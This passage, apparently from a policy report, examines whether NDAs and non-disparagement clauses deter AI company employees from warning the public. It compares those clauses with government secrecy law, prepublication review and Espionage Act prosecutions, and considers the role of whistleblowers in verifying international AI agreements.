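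The record of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at public companies, does not settle how common such suits would be. Gitau and colleagues report that the Labor Department dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the act. An employer could take this as evidence that many claims were weak. Grassley and Leahy, who had written the whistleblower provision, blamed the department for reading it too narrowly, and many of those who lost had worked for a private subsidiary.

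A dismissal at OpenAI shows why the burden of proof matters. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. A 90-day presumption of retaliation would have required OpenAI to rebut it with evidence. S. 1792 would already place a heavy burden on the company once she showed that her report had contributed to the dismissal, so the presumption would mainly help her establish that link.

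### The bill's chances in Congress

According to Senator Chuck Grassley's office, 22 groups support S. 1792, including the National Whistleblower Center, which wrote to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the bill. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

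Obernolte has also drafted a much larger bill with the Democrat Lori Trahan. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has its own section against retaliation, but it would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so if the override covered its employee protections, Californian safety staff could lose the ban on contracts that block reports and get a weaker federal rule instead.

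Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats are due to take over the majority that month, according to Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*. That coalition, the Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 53, according to a California State Assembly analysis, while Anthropic supported it.

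## Evidence on whether these clauses keep people quiet

In the earlier examples, an employee stays silent because of what she thinks her company might do, whether or not a judge would support it. Several studies test whether real people behave this way. Most cover ordinary American workers, and some concern non-compete clauses instead, in which an employee promises not to join a competitor for some time after leaving.

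### Clauses that judges would not enforce

California and a few other states refuse to enforce most non-competes, but companies there use them about as often as companies elsewhere. In *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*, Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020) used this fact and a 2014 survey of about 11,500 workers to separate the effect of signing a contract from the effect of the law behind it. People who had signed a non-compete changed jobs less often and were less likely to go to a competitor, even in states that do not enforce the clauses.

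An earlier draft, *Noncompetes and Employee Mobility* (2018), reports that workers without a non-compete put their chance of joining a competitor within a year at 12.8% on average. Comparable workers who had signed one put it about 2.5 percentage points lower, and the strictness of state law made no real difference. Signers also wanted about 20% more pay to join a competitor than they otherwise would have.

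Workers' beliefs about enforcement mattered much more than the law itself. Those who expected their employer to sue and a court to enforce the clause were nearly 60 percentage points more likely to have turned down a competitor's offer because of it. Workers whose employer had reminded them of the clause were 39 points more likely to have done so, and beliefs mattered much less once the researchers accounted for these reminders. The 39-point difference probably overstates the effect of a reminder alone, since companies tend to remind the workers they are most willing to sue.

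The survey can't prove that the clauses caused any of this. For example, good employers may use non-competes more often, and people stay with good employers anyway. Two-thirds of those who had ever signed a non-compete said it had never affected a decision about changing jobs.

Workers are often wrong about whether a clause is enforceable. About 70% of employees in states that do not enforce non-competes thought the clauses were enforceable, compared with about 75% in states that do, according to a review of Prescott and Starr's *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* on the legal site Jotwell. The law therefore had hardly any influence on what people believed. Telling workers the truth only partly removed the clauses' effect. The invented employee in the first section reacts the same way when a lawyer tells her that her clause is void. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *Deterring Unenforceable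 Terms*, argues that companies benefit from such mistakes and therefore have a reason to keep void clauses in their contracts.

Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr, in *Clause and Effect*, ran an experiment that avoids the survey's main weakness. Two finance firms made about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters, and the researchers randomly chose which offers contained a non-compete. Leaving it out increased movement between competing employers by 36% to 52%. The researchers found no sign that removing the non-compete led to leaks of secrets, though every contract still included an NDA. Many workers seemed unaware of the non-compete until the firm contacted them after the job had ended. OpenAI's staff could hardly have overlooked their clause, because the company presented it when they left and gave them a week to sign.

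### Reviews, news stories and safety inspections

The best evidence on whether people criticise their employers, as opposed to whether they change jobs, comes from California, New Jersey and Illinois. These states limited NDAs in 2019 and 2020, after the #MeToo movement had exposed how companies used them to hide sexual harassment. The new laws mainly stopped companies from using contracts to conceal unlawful conduct at work.

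Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, studied reviews on Glassdoor, a website where current and former employees rate their employers. They compared the change in reviews in the three states with the change elsewhere, then checked whether the difference was larger in industries that use NDAs heavily. Such a pattern would be hard to explain by a national trend, which would appear in every state, or by a purely local one, which would appear in every industry.

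After the laws passed, the average rating fell by about 6%, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), which summarises the final version of the study. A company with 3.5 stars out of five would have dropped to about 3.3. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%, and the section on a company's faults grew about 8% longer, while the section on its merits stayed the same length. In the 2022 version, reviewers also became about 20% less likely to hide details such as their job title, which suggests they were less afraid of retaliation.

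*Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an early draft, finds that safety and other working conditions improved after such laws, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that workplaces became worse. A more serious difficulty is that the laws passed amid heavy news coverage of NDAs, which may itself have encouraged people to speak. Sockin and colleagues attribute 20% to 30% of the effects on ratings and concealment to this coverage.

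Employees also talked more to journalists. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) compared press coverage from 2018 to 2021 of companies based in the three states and companies based elsewhere. Negative articles about companies in the three states became more common, and more articles cited employees or anonymous sources. The increase came from stories on topics such as lawsuits and crime, with no change in financial news. This fits the laws, which left trade secrets protected, and makes a general rise in hostile reporting a less likely explanation.

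Cheng, Li and Yang, in *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, find that whistleblower reports also prompted more inspections by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in states that restricted NDAs. This is the most surprising of these results because federal law already protected employees who complained to OSHA, so their NDAs should not have deterred these reports. Broad clauses therefore seem to discourage even speech that the law allows.

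These studies all rely on much the same few legal changes, so an unrelated change in California in 2019 could have skewed all their results. Sockin and Holstead and their colleagues also count non-disparagement clauses as a kind of NDA, so their results can't show which of the two kept people quiet. The laws mainly freed people to talk about illegal conduct. They would not have helped the tester with a failed but lawful safety test, and these studies can't show whether people like her would speak if a law did free them.

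### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied people who did speak. To help governments design an office for AI whistleblowers, they researched 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, typically spending 90 to 180 minutes on each. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy.

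At least 26 of the 30 people who spoke out acted partly for moral reasons. At least 57% suffered retaliation, and at least 43% damaged their careers. Before they spoke, at least 14 had to overcome social pressure, 13 fear of retaliation, and 12 doubt that anyone would act on their report. Only five clearly had to overcome fear of legal consequences, although the evidence was too thin to tell in another 13 cases.

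The sample could not include anyone whom a legal threat had silenced, so this result can't establish that legal threats deter few people. The more effective a threat is, the less often it appears in the histories of people who spoke. Suppose 100 insiders know about wrongdoing. Sixty of them fear a lawsuit, and five of those speak. Of the 40 who do not fear one, 20 speak. Only five of the 25 speakers, or 20%, had feared a lawsuit, so a study of the speakers would make lawsuits look unimportant, even though only 8% of the frightened insiders spoke, compared with half of the others.

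Beri and Baker acknowledge this problem and tried to reduce it by noting what they could learn about colleagues who had stayed silent. Their sample is also skewed towards famous cases, which probably explains why only four of the 30 sought anonymity.

At least 77% of the whistleblowers first reported while they still worked for the organisation. People receive exit papers like OpenAI's later, when they leave. If AI staff also tend to report while still employed, the fear of losing their job and unvested equity may keep more of them quiet than any promise they sign on leaving.

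### Surveys of AI staff

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency, a commercial firm, in which 82% of "AI workers" said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing equity or vesting.

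The 40% figure is poor evidence about contracts. "AI workers" can include people with little connection to the leading laboratories, and a concern about accuracy may be minor. More importantly, neither an NDA nor a non-disparagement clause ordinarily prevents an employee from raising a problem with her colleagues. These workers apparently feared annoying a manager who could dismiss them before their equity vested.

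AIWI has designed a more useful survey with Coventry University about what stops employees from speaking up. It is open only to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Because responses are anonymous, AIWI checks that respondents are genuine partly by asking trivial questions that only insiders could answer. Unlike case studies, the survey can reach people who have never spoken in public, though the most frightened employees may not trust it. AIWI plans to publish a report.

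### From ordinary workers to AI researchers

These effects are almost certainly different in size for a few thousand highly paid researchers. A Glassdoor reviewer risks a lawyer's letter and perhaps her job. At OpenAI, each year of average stock pay adds $1.5 million to what an employee could lose, so the same clause should frighten her more.

A highly educated employee can afford a good lawyer and find another job more easily. Even so, in the 2014 survey, 41% of non-compete signers with more than a bachelor's degree said the agreement had influenced at least one decision about moving or staying, compared with about a third of signers overall. They were also more likely to have stayed with an employer for fear of a lawsuit, perhaps because companies sue such people more often.

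It is harder to stay anonymous at an AI company. In the study by Holstead and colleagues, the rise in non-financial news came mainly from companies with large workforces, where a source is hard to identify among thousands of colleagues. If only nine people know the result of a safety test, the company can question all of them. Many AI researchers also know each other, so a reputation for leaking can follow someone to her next employer.

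However, some AI researchers have a much stronger reason to speak than someone with a bad manager. A person who believes her company may cause a catastrophe can accept losses that would silence almost anyone else, as Daniel Kokotajlo did when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers. So a clause could deter most AI company staff more effectively than it deters ordinary workers, and still fail to deter the few who are most alarmed.

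### Before and after May 2024

Former OpenAI employees had concerns about the company, but few criticised it in public before Piper revealed its exit terms in May 2024. In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a government-commissioned report in which workers at several leading AI companies expressed serious worries about safety that they were not sharing with the public.

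The *Right to Warn* letter appeared less than two weeks after OpenAI released most former staff from the ban on criticism. The timing suggests the ban had kept people quiet, but Piper's reporting had also made criticism of OpenAI more newsworthy, and Jan Leike's resignation in May had drawn attention to safety there. OpenAI is also a single company, with no comparison group like the other 47 states.

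Ending the ban did not lead to regular disclosures either. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, knew of no new whistleblower or retaliation case at OpenAI between its summer report and November 2025. Outsiders cannot tell whether staff had nothing to report in those months or whether their NDAs, the hope of selling shares and ordinary caution kept them quiet.

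Insiders spoke out much more in 2026. In one week in February, an Anthropic researcher resigned, partly to write poetry about "the place we find ourselves", and an OpenAI researcher left over ethical concerns (Axios, 2026, *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*). In July, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. It had over 1,200 signatures by 29 July (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and later over 1,300 (Fortune, 2026).

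The letter shows that AI staff can discuss the dangers of their work in public. It is weaker evidence that they feel free to criticise their employers, because it asks the government for help and accuses no company. Senior executives also signed it, so a junior researcher could reasonably assume that signing was safe. OpenAI and Anthropic together have about 9,300 employees, and 86% of them would not have signed even if every signatory had worked at one of the two companies. Many of those who did not sign may simply disagree with the letter.

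The resignations that autumn brought sharper criticism. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, and David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left OpenAI. Both publicly criticised the companies they were leaving, and their contracts probably left them much freer to do so than someone leaving OpenAI in early 2024. Anthropic had begun removing non-disparagement clauses from its severance agreements in June 2024, before Coxon joined in 2026, and people who resign seldom get severance. OpenAI had dropped the clause from its standard exit papers in May 2024, so unless Robinson agreed to special terms, he was free to criticise the company as long as he kept its secrets.

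These two resignations aren't evidence that non-disparagement clauses fail to deter people, because neither man was likely to be bound by one. They are consistent with the view that people speak more once companies drop such clauses, but the models had also become far more capable by 2026, which gave people more to warn about. Sofia Liguori and Sarah Wynn-Williams are better examples of people whom such clauses didn't deter. Liguori defied Google DeepMind's lifetime ban in October, and Wynn-Williams published her book despite her agreement with Meta, though an arbitrator then stopped her from promoting it.

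A fairer test would be to list everyone who left an AI company in a given year, find out what each person signed, and count how many later criticised the company. OpenAI's mutual agreements allow a rough version of this test, because the company kept them in force when it released other former staff from their non-disparagement obligations. But the signatories were mostly senior people, who have other reasons to be discreet.

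### Leaks and reports to regulators

A non-disparagement clause is most useful against someone who speaks under her own name, because the company knows whom to pursue. An anonymous source may also break her NDA, but the company has to identify her first.

A hypothetical employee has $2 million in vested equity and would give up $150,000 to criticise her company openly. She sees a 10% chance that it would respond by cancelling her equity, which would also cost her $100,000 in legal fees. Her expected cost is $210,000, so she does not speak openly. If she leaks anonymously instead, she thinks the company has a 5% chance of identifying her and would then be 50% likely to cancel her equity. That is a 2.5% chance overall, and an expected cost of $52,500. Fewer people will believe an unnamed source, but if the leak is worth half as much to her as open criticism, or $75,000, she still leaks. If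 so few people know the secret that the company has a 20% chance of identifying her, the expected cost returns to $210,000 and she tells nobody.

Recent disclosures follow much the same pattern. Coxon and Robinson gave their names and mostly offered judgements about their companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) used more than two dozen sources to describe internal debates at both companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be safely released. Companies normally treat such discussions as confidential, so some of the sources probably broke their NDAs. The contracts may have affected who gave a name more than whether the public heard the concern.

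AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* collects six cases of named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous reports from AI and other large technology companies. Anonymous reports make up 73% of the total, whereas 13% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample sought anonymity. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for AI staff, because AIWI works with people who want to stay anonymous and lists of famous whistleblowers leave most of them out.

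Reports to regulators are the hardest to count because most never become public. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid rewards to 47 people, according to Beri and Baker, so AI company staff could have sent it dozens of warnings without anyone outside the agency knowing. The law protects many reports to regulators, but if Cheng and colleagues are right about OSHA, broad clauses discourage some people from making even the protected ones. Such reports can have large effects, as when one insider in AIWI's collection gave US regulators safety information that contributed to the recall of two million vehicles.

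## State classification compared with private contracts

Governments also use contracts to silence insiders. The CIA makes its staff promise not to publish anything about its work without permission, and it can enforce that promise in a civil lawsuit without bringing criminal charges.

### Frank Snepp's book

Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published *Decent Interval*, a book about the agency's activities in South Vietnam, without showing it to the agency first. When he joined in 1968, he had promised to submit his writing for review, and he made much the same promise when he left in 1976. The government sued him, but conceded for the purposes of the lawsuit that the book contained no classified information.

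In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that everything Snepp earned from his book belonged to the government. He had already received about $60,000 in advances, more than $300,000 in today's money.

In Snepp v. United States, the Supreme Court majority reasoned that Snepp, a former CIA officer, had betrayed a position of trust by skipping prepublication review, regardless of what his book contained. A former officer may not realise that a harmless-looking detail identifies a source, but the agency knows enough to check. The CIA's director testified that sources had stopped working with the agency after Snepp's book and others like it.

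The justices then had to choose a penalty. Nobody could put a figure on the harm, and they thought a token sum was "certain to deter no one". To win punitive damages, the government might have had to reveal secrets in court. They therefore chose a remedy they called "swift and sure", a constructive trust, under which the law treats the money as if Snepp had been holding it for the government all along.

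Companies face the same difficulty in proving harm, and they solve it with clawbacks and liquidated damages. The constructive trust imposed on Snepp took only what he gained by breaking his promise. If he had told his story to a newspaper for nothing, there would have been no money to take. The majority saw it as a merit of this remedy that it could not cost him a sum "out of all proportion to his gain". The companies' remedies have no such limit. Daniel Kokotajlo stood to lose $1.7 million he had earned by working at OpenAI, and Meta's $50,000 for each breach does not depend on what Sarah Wynn-Williams earns by speaking. Leaving criminal law aside, the CIA's contract was therefore milder than either company's.

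Justice Stevens, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the CIA could have removed only classified material from Snepp's book and, since there was none, would have had to approve it unchanged. He concluded that the profits came from Snepp's own legitimate work and were a windfall for the government. Stevens compared Snepp's promise to submit his writing for review to a non-compete clause, which judges enforce only as far as it reasonably protects a legitimate interest. Most such clauses would fail without an end date. He also warned that an agency could use its power of review to delay a critical book or make the author tone it down.

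The majority replied in a footnote that private law on competition had no bearing on a contract the CIA made under its statutory duty to protect its sources. Stevens has the better argument about the money, but the majority has the better one about who should judge what is safe to publish. The footnote makes it hard for a company to rely on *Snepp*, because no statute requires OpenAI or Meta to protect its reputation.

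The rule is still in use. In 2020 a judge gave the government a claim to more than $5 million that Edward Snowden had earned from speeches and from a memoir he had not submitted for review.

### Prepublication review since Snepp

People with access to classified information sign a standard form promising not to reveal it during their employment "and at all times thereafter". Those with access to the most sensitive intelligence sign a second form, which requires them to submit relevant writing, including fiction, for review before publication. The Defense Department's rules cover contractors as well as its own staff. Five former employees of security agencies challenged the whole system of review, but a federal appeals court rejected their case in *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), in an opinion by Judge Niemeyer.

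The agencies aim to review most writing within about a month, but books can take much longer. The CIA took 11 months to review a book by Melvin Goodman, who believed all the changes it wanted were meant to spare it embarrassment. Richard Immerman waited about six months for the first decision on his history of the CIA. He appealed and eventually published roughly 80% of what the agencies had first removed. Timothy Edgar thought some of the cuts to his book were unjustified but accepted them, partly to stay on good terms with the reviewers.

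The judges accepted that the rules discouraged lawful speech. The five plaintiffs could sue only because the rules were "likely to deter a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking. The judges still upheld the rules as a reasonable way to protect secrets. They noted that an author has to submit a great deal of writing, but the agencies may remove only a little of it. They also held that the plaintiffs had given up most of their objections by signing voluntarily.

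The five had challenged the rules as a whole, so the decision does not stop an author from challenging an unreasonable delay to a particular book. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 23 May 2022, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a group that gives journalists legal help. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which represented the five, says the system now restricts millions of people for life.

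Prepublication review has one advantage for the author, which is that she can publish her manuscript without fear of a lawsuit once the agency approves it. AI companies have no comparable duty to tell a former employee in advance which sentences they would object to.

### Prison

No single American law makes every leak of classified information a crime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (2017). Prosecutors mostly use the Espionage Act of 1917, which has three main provisions:

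- Section 793 covers giving national defence information to anyone not entitled to it, or keeping it without permission. The maximum is 10 years in prison for each offence.
- Section 794 covers passing such information to a foreign government, intending or having reason to believe that it will harm the United States or help another country. The maximum is life in prison or, in some cases, death.
- Section 798 covers codes and intercepted communications, with a maximum of 10 years.

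The Act does not let defendants argue that the disclosure served the public interest, as the Freedom of the Press Foundation points out. A judge can still consider a good motive at sentencing.

On 9 May 2017, Reality Winner, a contractor at a government facility in Georgia, printed a top-secret report on Russian attempts to hack American voting systems and sent it to a news website. The FBI arrested her 25 days later. An internal check had found that, of the six people who printed the report, only Winner had emailed the website from her work computer. She was sentenced to five years and three months, according to the Department of Justice's *Federal Government Contractor Sentenced for Removing and Transmitting Classified Materials*. The prosecutor called this the longest sentence yet for a disclosure to the media, according to the Washington Examiner's *NSA leaker Reality Winner gets more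 than 5 years in prison*. That comparison excludes military courts. A military court sentenced Chelsea Manning to 35 years for leaking to WikiLeaks, though President Obama commuted her sentence after seven years, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation.

Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman, posted hundreds of pages of classified documents on the chat platform Discord. He pleaded guilty to six counts carrying a combined maximum of 60 years and was sentenced to 15. His sentence is a poor guide to what a whistleblower should expect. He was trying to impress friends online, and his superiors had already warned him twice about his searches, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*.

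On 4 December 2026 a judge sentenced John Bolton, a former national security adviser to President Trump, to six months in prison for sending classified information to relatives, according to the Associated Press' *Ex-Trump national security adviser Bolton gets 6 months in prison* (2026). Bolton had also paid the government $2.25 million, but the judge said this was not enough to keep him out of prison. He had become a prominent critic of Trump, and *Espionage Act Now An Even Bigger Political Weapon* (Gosztola, 2026) calls the case retribution. A court did find that Bolton had broken the law, but a government that chooses which offenders to prosecute can still frighten its critics more than its supporters.

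Few leaks lead to prosecution. The legal scholar David Pozen estimated in 2013 that the government had historically charged well under 1% of people who broke the leak laws. Many leakers are senior officials whose superiors tolerate or even want the leak. A junior employee who embarrasses the government, and whose name is in a printing log, is much more likely to be charged. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a CIA contractor, and accused him of passing intelligence reports to a journalist, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist*.

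Intelligence staff can lawfully report wrongdoing to an inspector general, the official who investigates an agency from within, or to the intelligence committees in Congress (PolicyRisk lists both). For urgent concerns, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether a complaint is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to Congress. This procedure can work under pressure. In 2019 the acting head of national intelligence at first withheld a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president, but Congress received it within weeks and impeached Trump over the matter. The law forbids retaliation for such reports, but an employee who suffers it generally has to complain to officials rather than sue.

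### The two systems compared

| | State secrecy | Private contracts |
|---|---|---|
| What is covered | Classified information, but not opinions | Confidential information (NDA); opinions and true statements (non-disparagement clause) |
| Who is bound | Staff and contractors with access; parts of the Espionage Act apply to anyone | Mainly people who signed |
| Penalty | Prison, loss of clearance, loss of book earnings | Loss of equity, damages, a fixed sum for each breach |
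| Chance of action | Low for leaks in general, high for a junior employee who is easy to trace | Mostly unknown; OpenAI says it never cancelled vested units, while Meta took action |
| Speed | Winner: arrest after 25 days | Meta: order five days after its request |
| Publicity | Public charges and sentence | Usually private arbitration |
| Effect on publishers | Judges very rarely stop publication; prosecution is possible but rare | Publishers are not bound unless they agreed to be |
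| Duration | For life, unless the information is declassified | Often indefinite; for life in some cases |
| Lawful exceptions | Inspectors general and congressional committees | Reports to some regulators; in Britain, sometimes newspapers |
| How it is lifted | The government declassifies the information or approves the text | The company can release everyone by letter |

If a former CIA officer writes an article that calls the agency's management careless but contains no secrets, the reviewers have no right to remove the criticism. Someone who signed OpenAI's old exit papers could not safely say the same about OpenAI. The judges in *Edgar* did allow agencies to remove some facts that were already public, because a former official who repeats a rumour can confirm that it is true. Another country may act on that confirmation, so the agencies have a better reason to ban true statements than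 a company usually has.

Both systems can punish people without a trial. An agency can withdraw an employee's security clearance, which ends most careers in intelligence, and judges seldom question its reasons. A private company can cancel equity units in its own records. The government can even take back earned pay. Under a law mentioned in the *Snepp* dissent, people convicted of certain secrecy crimes lose their government pensions. But a conviction requires a guilty plea or proof beyond reasonable doubt, whereas OpenAI's clawback required only that 60 days pass without a signature.

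Neither classification nor a private contract is good at stopping a publisher. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. As of 2017, the government had never prosecuted a traditional news organisation for publishing leaked secrets, according to the Congressional Research Service. However, Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty to an Espionage Act charge in 2024. When the government tried to stop John Bolton's memoir in 2020, a judge refused because copies were already in shops and newsrooms, though he thought Bolton had probably put national security at risk. *Careless People* also stayed on sale, but Wynn-Williams could not promote it.

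Publicity about how secrecy is enforced helps the government but harms a company. Prosecutors announce sentences partly to deter others, and one said after Reality Winner's sentencing that he hoped it would prevent similar leaks. Anyone can read the government's standard secrecy form online, whereas OpenAI kept its exit terms secret and dropped its ban on criticism once they became public.

### An official and a researcher

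In the model from the first section, a person stays silent if q × L + C is greater than B. Suppose a former official and a former AI researcher each know about a failed safety test. Each could criticise their former employer without revealing any secret, or give the secret test report to a newspaper.

The researcher has $2 million in vested equity, which her contract lets the company cancel, and a legal defence would cost her $100,000. She estimates a 10% chance of losing the equity if she only criticises the company and a 20% chance if she hands over the report.

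The official can submit her criticism for review. The time and delay would be as bad for her as losing $20,000, but she would face no legal risk once the agency approved it. If she leaks the report instead, she expects a 25% chance of conviction and, if convicted, five years in prison, about what Winner received. She considers each year in prison as bad as losing $1 million, and a conviction would also cost her $1 million in pay and pension, so her L is $6 million. Her defence would cost $300,000. These figures are invented.

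| | Criticism without secrets | Secret report to a newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| Official | $20,000 | $1,800,000 |

If B is $150,000 for both women, the official publishes her criticism, the researcher says nothing, and neither leaks the report. The contract then deters leaking as well as the threat of prison does, but it also prevents criticism that the state would have allowed. If B is $1 million, the researcher gives the report to the newspaper and the official still does not.

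The result depends heavily on q, the official's estimate of her chance of conviction, and also on the researcher's equity. If q were only 5%, the official's expected cost of leaking would be $600,000, not much more than the researcher's. If the researcher had $10 million in equity that her company could cancel, her expected cost would be $2.1 million, which is more than the official's.

### Where contracts come close

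The $10 million case is the best evidence for the claim that contracts deter insiders almost as well as classification. Few officials own that much, but many employees of AI companies do because the companies pay heavily in equity. A company can also act on weaker grounds than a prosecutor, since it does not have to prove a crime to a jury. The First Amendment at least requires the government to show that its restrictions on former staff are reasonable, but it hardly limits a private employer.

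Workers tend to obey clauses that no judge would enforce, as studies of non-competes have found. A company can therefore deter many people without suing anyone, and a government that rarely prosecutes relies on much the same effect. Either threat is probably enough to silence someone who would like to warn the public but has a family to support.

### Where they fall short

A donor could promise to repay a researcher for the equity she loses by speaking, or a legal fund could pay for her defence, and either would lower her financial risk. Neither offer would remove an official's main fear, which is prison. Prison also deters people who own very little, whereas a company has only a weak hold over an employee who joined last month and has little equity to lose.

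The state can also find and pursue people in ways a company cannot. The FBI can obtain search warrants and phone records before anyone has been charged. A company can check its own computers, but it needs a judge's permission to search a former employee's phone. Snowden has lived in Russia since 2013 to avoid trial. By contrast, Google backed down within about two weeks when Sofia Liguori defied its lifetime ban on criticism.

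OpenAI gave up even faster, within a week of the first press report. A company that competes for a few thousand researchers risks losing them to competitors if it looks like a bully for long. People who want to be American intelligence officers have fewer alternatives, and the rule in *Snepp* has survived for 46 years despite constant criticism. The claim about contracts is therefore right about criticism, which contracts can deter even more strongly than classification does. The claim is much weaker for secrets, particularly when the person who knows them is determined to speak.

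### Exposing a hidden AI project

Determined people matter most when a company or government hides an AI project, because one of them may be enough to expose it. If n people know about the project and each independently has a chance p of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 200 people know about a secret project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of exposure is 87%. If contracts halve each person's chance of reporting, the chance of exposure is still 63%. If the threat of prison cuts each person's chance by nine-tenths, the chance of exposure falls to 18%. But a company can get the same 18% without threatening anyone, by telling only 20 people. This becomes easier as AI agents take over more of the research. These figures assume that people decide independently, and a company that picks its most loyal staff for the project will have a lower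 chance of exposure than they suggest.

Two proposals for international agreements on AI rely partly on such insiders. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely separate ways for countries to check one another's compliance. Three use technology in or around AI chips, and three use people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. Whistleblowers would report privately and only on a narrow range of subjects. Baker, Kulp and colleagues note that whistleblower programmes need no new technology and could start soon, but their success depends on how many people are involved in cheating and how loyal they are.

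*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and restrict research that could lead to AI far more capable than people. Whistleblowers would help find hidden chips and forbidden research. They would probably matter most for research, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, while a new algorithm may leave little trace outside its inventors' memories.

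Either plan would work badly unless member governments voided contracts that stop staff from reporting to inspectors. Voiding those contracts is the easier part, because a legislature can do it in a single section, as Britain did for protected disclosures with section 43J.

State secrecy is a harder problem than private contracts, because a government that wanted to cheat could classify its own project. An American who described the project to a Chinese inspector might then be charged under section 794, with a possible life sentence. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. To protect whistleblowers, the agreement's members would have to change their secrecy laws as well as their employment laws, and a government that planned to cheat would have a strong incentive to find an exception.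 Whistleblowers are therefore likely to be more useful for catching a company that deceives its government than for catching a government that breaks an agreement.

### Staff bound by both

Some employees of AI companies can be bound by both state classification and private contracts. Breese reports that Google's April 2026 contract lets the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose", including planning missions and choosing targets. An engineer who needs access to classified information for such work must hold a security clearance and sign the government's secrecy form as well as her contract with Google. The US normally grants clearances only to its citizens, so few of DeepMind's London staff are likely to be bound by both.

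Suppose a Google engineer learns that a model picks the wrong targets in a classified test, and that it failed a similar unclassified test at Google. She could go to prison for revealing the classified result, and Google could sue her for revealing the unclassified one. If her contract also banned criticism, as some British DeepMind contracts do, she could not even safely say that she had lost confidence in the model.

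Approval from either the government or the employer does not bind the other. If the Pentagon approved a Google employee's article, Google could still object to it, and Google cannot declassify anything. She might have to submit even an article that revealed no secrets to the Defense Department, since its review covers official information about "subjects of significant concern to the DoD". A British employee who worked on British military secrets would also lose the protection of section 43J, because the law does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime.

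An AI researcher employed by a defence contractor has broader protection for reporting dangers than most AI researchers. A federal law protects contractor employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to a member of Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials, even if the danger does not involve a broken law. No contract can waive this protection. It does not cover work for intelligence agencies, and the researcher could give classified results only to someone cleared to receive them.
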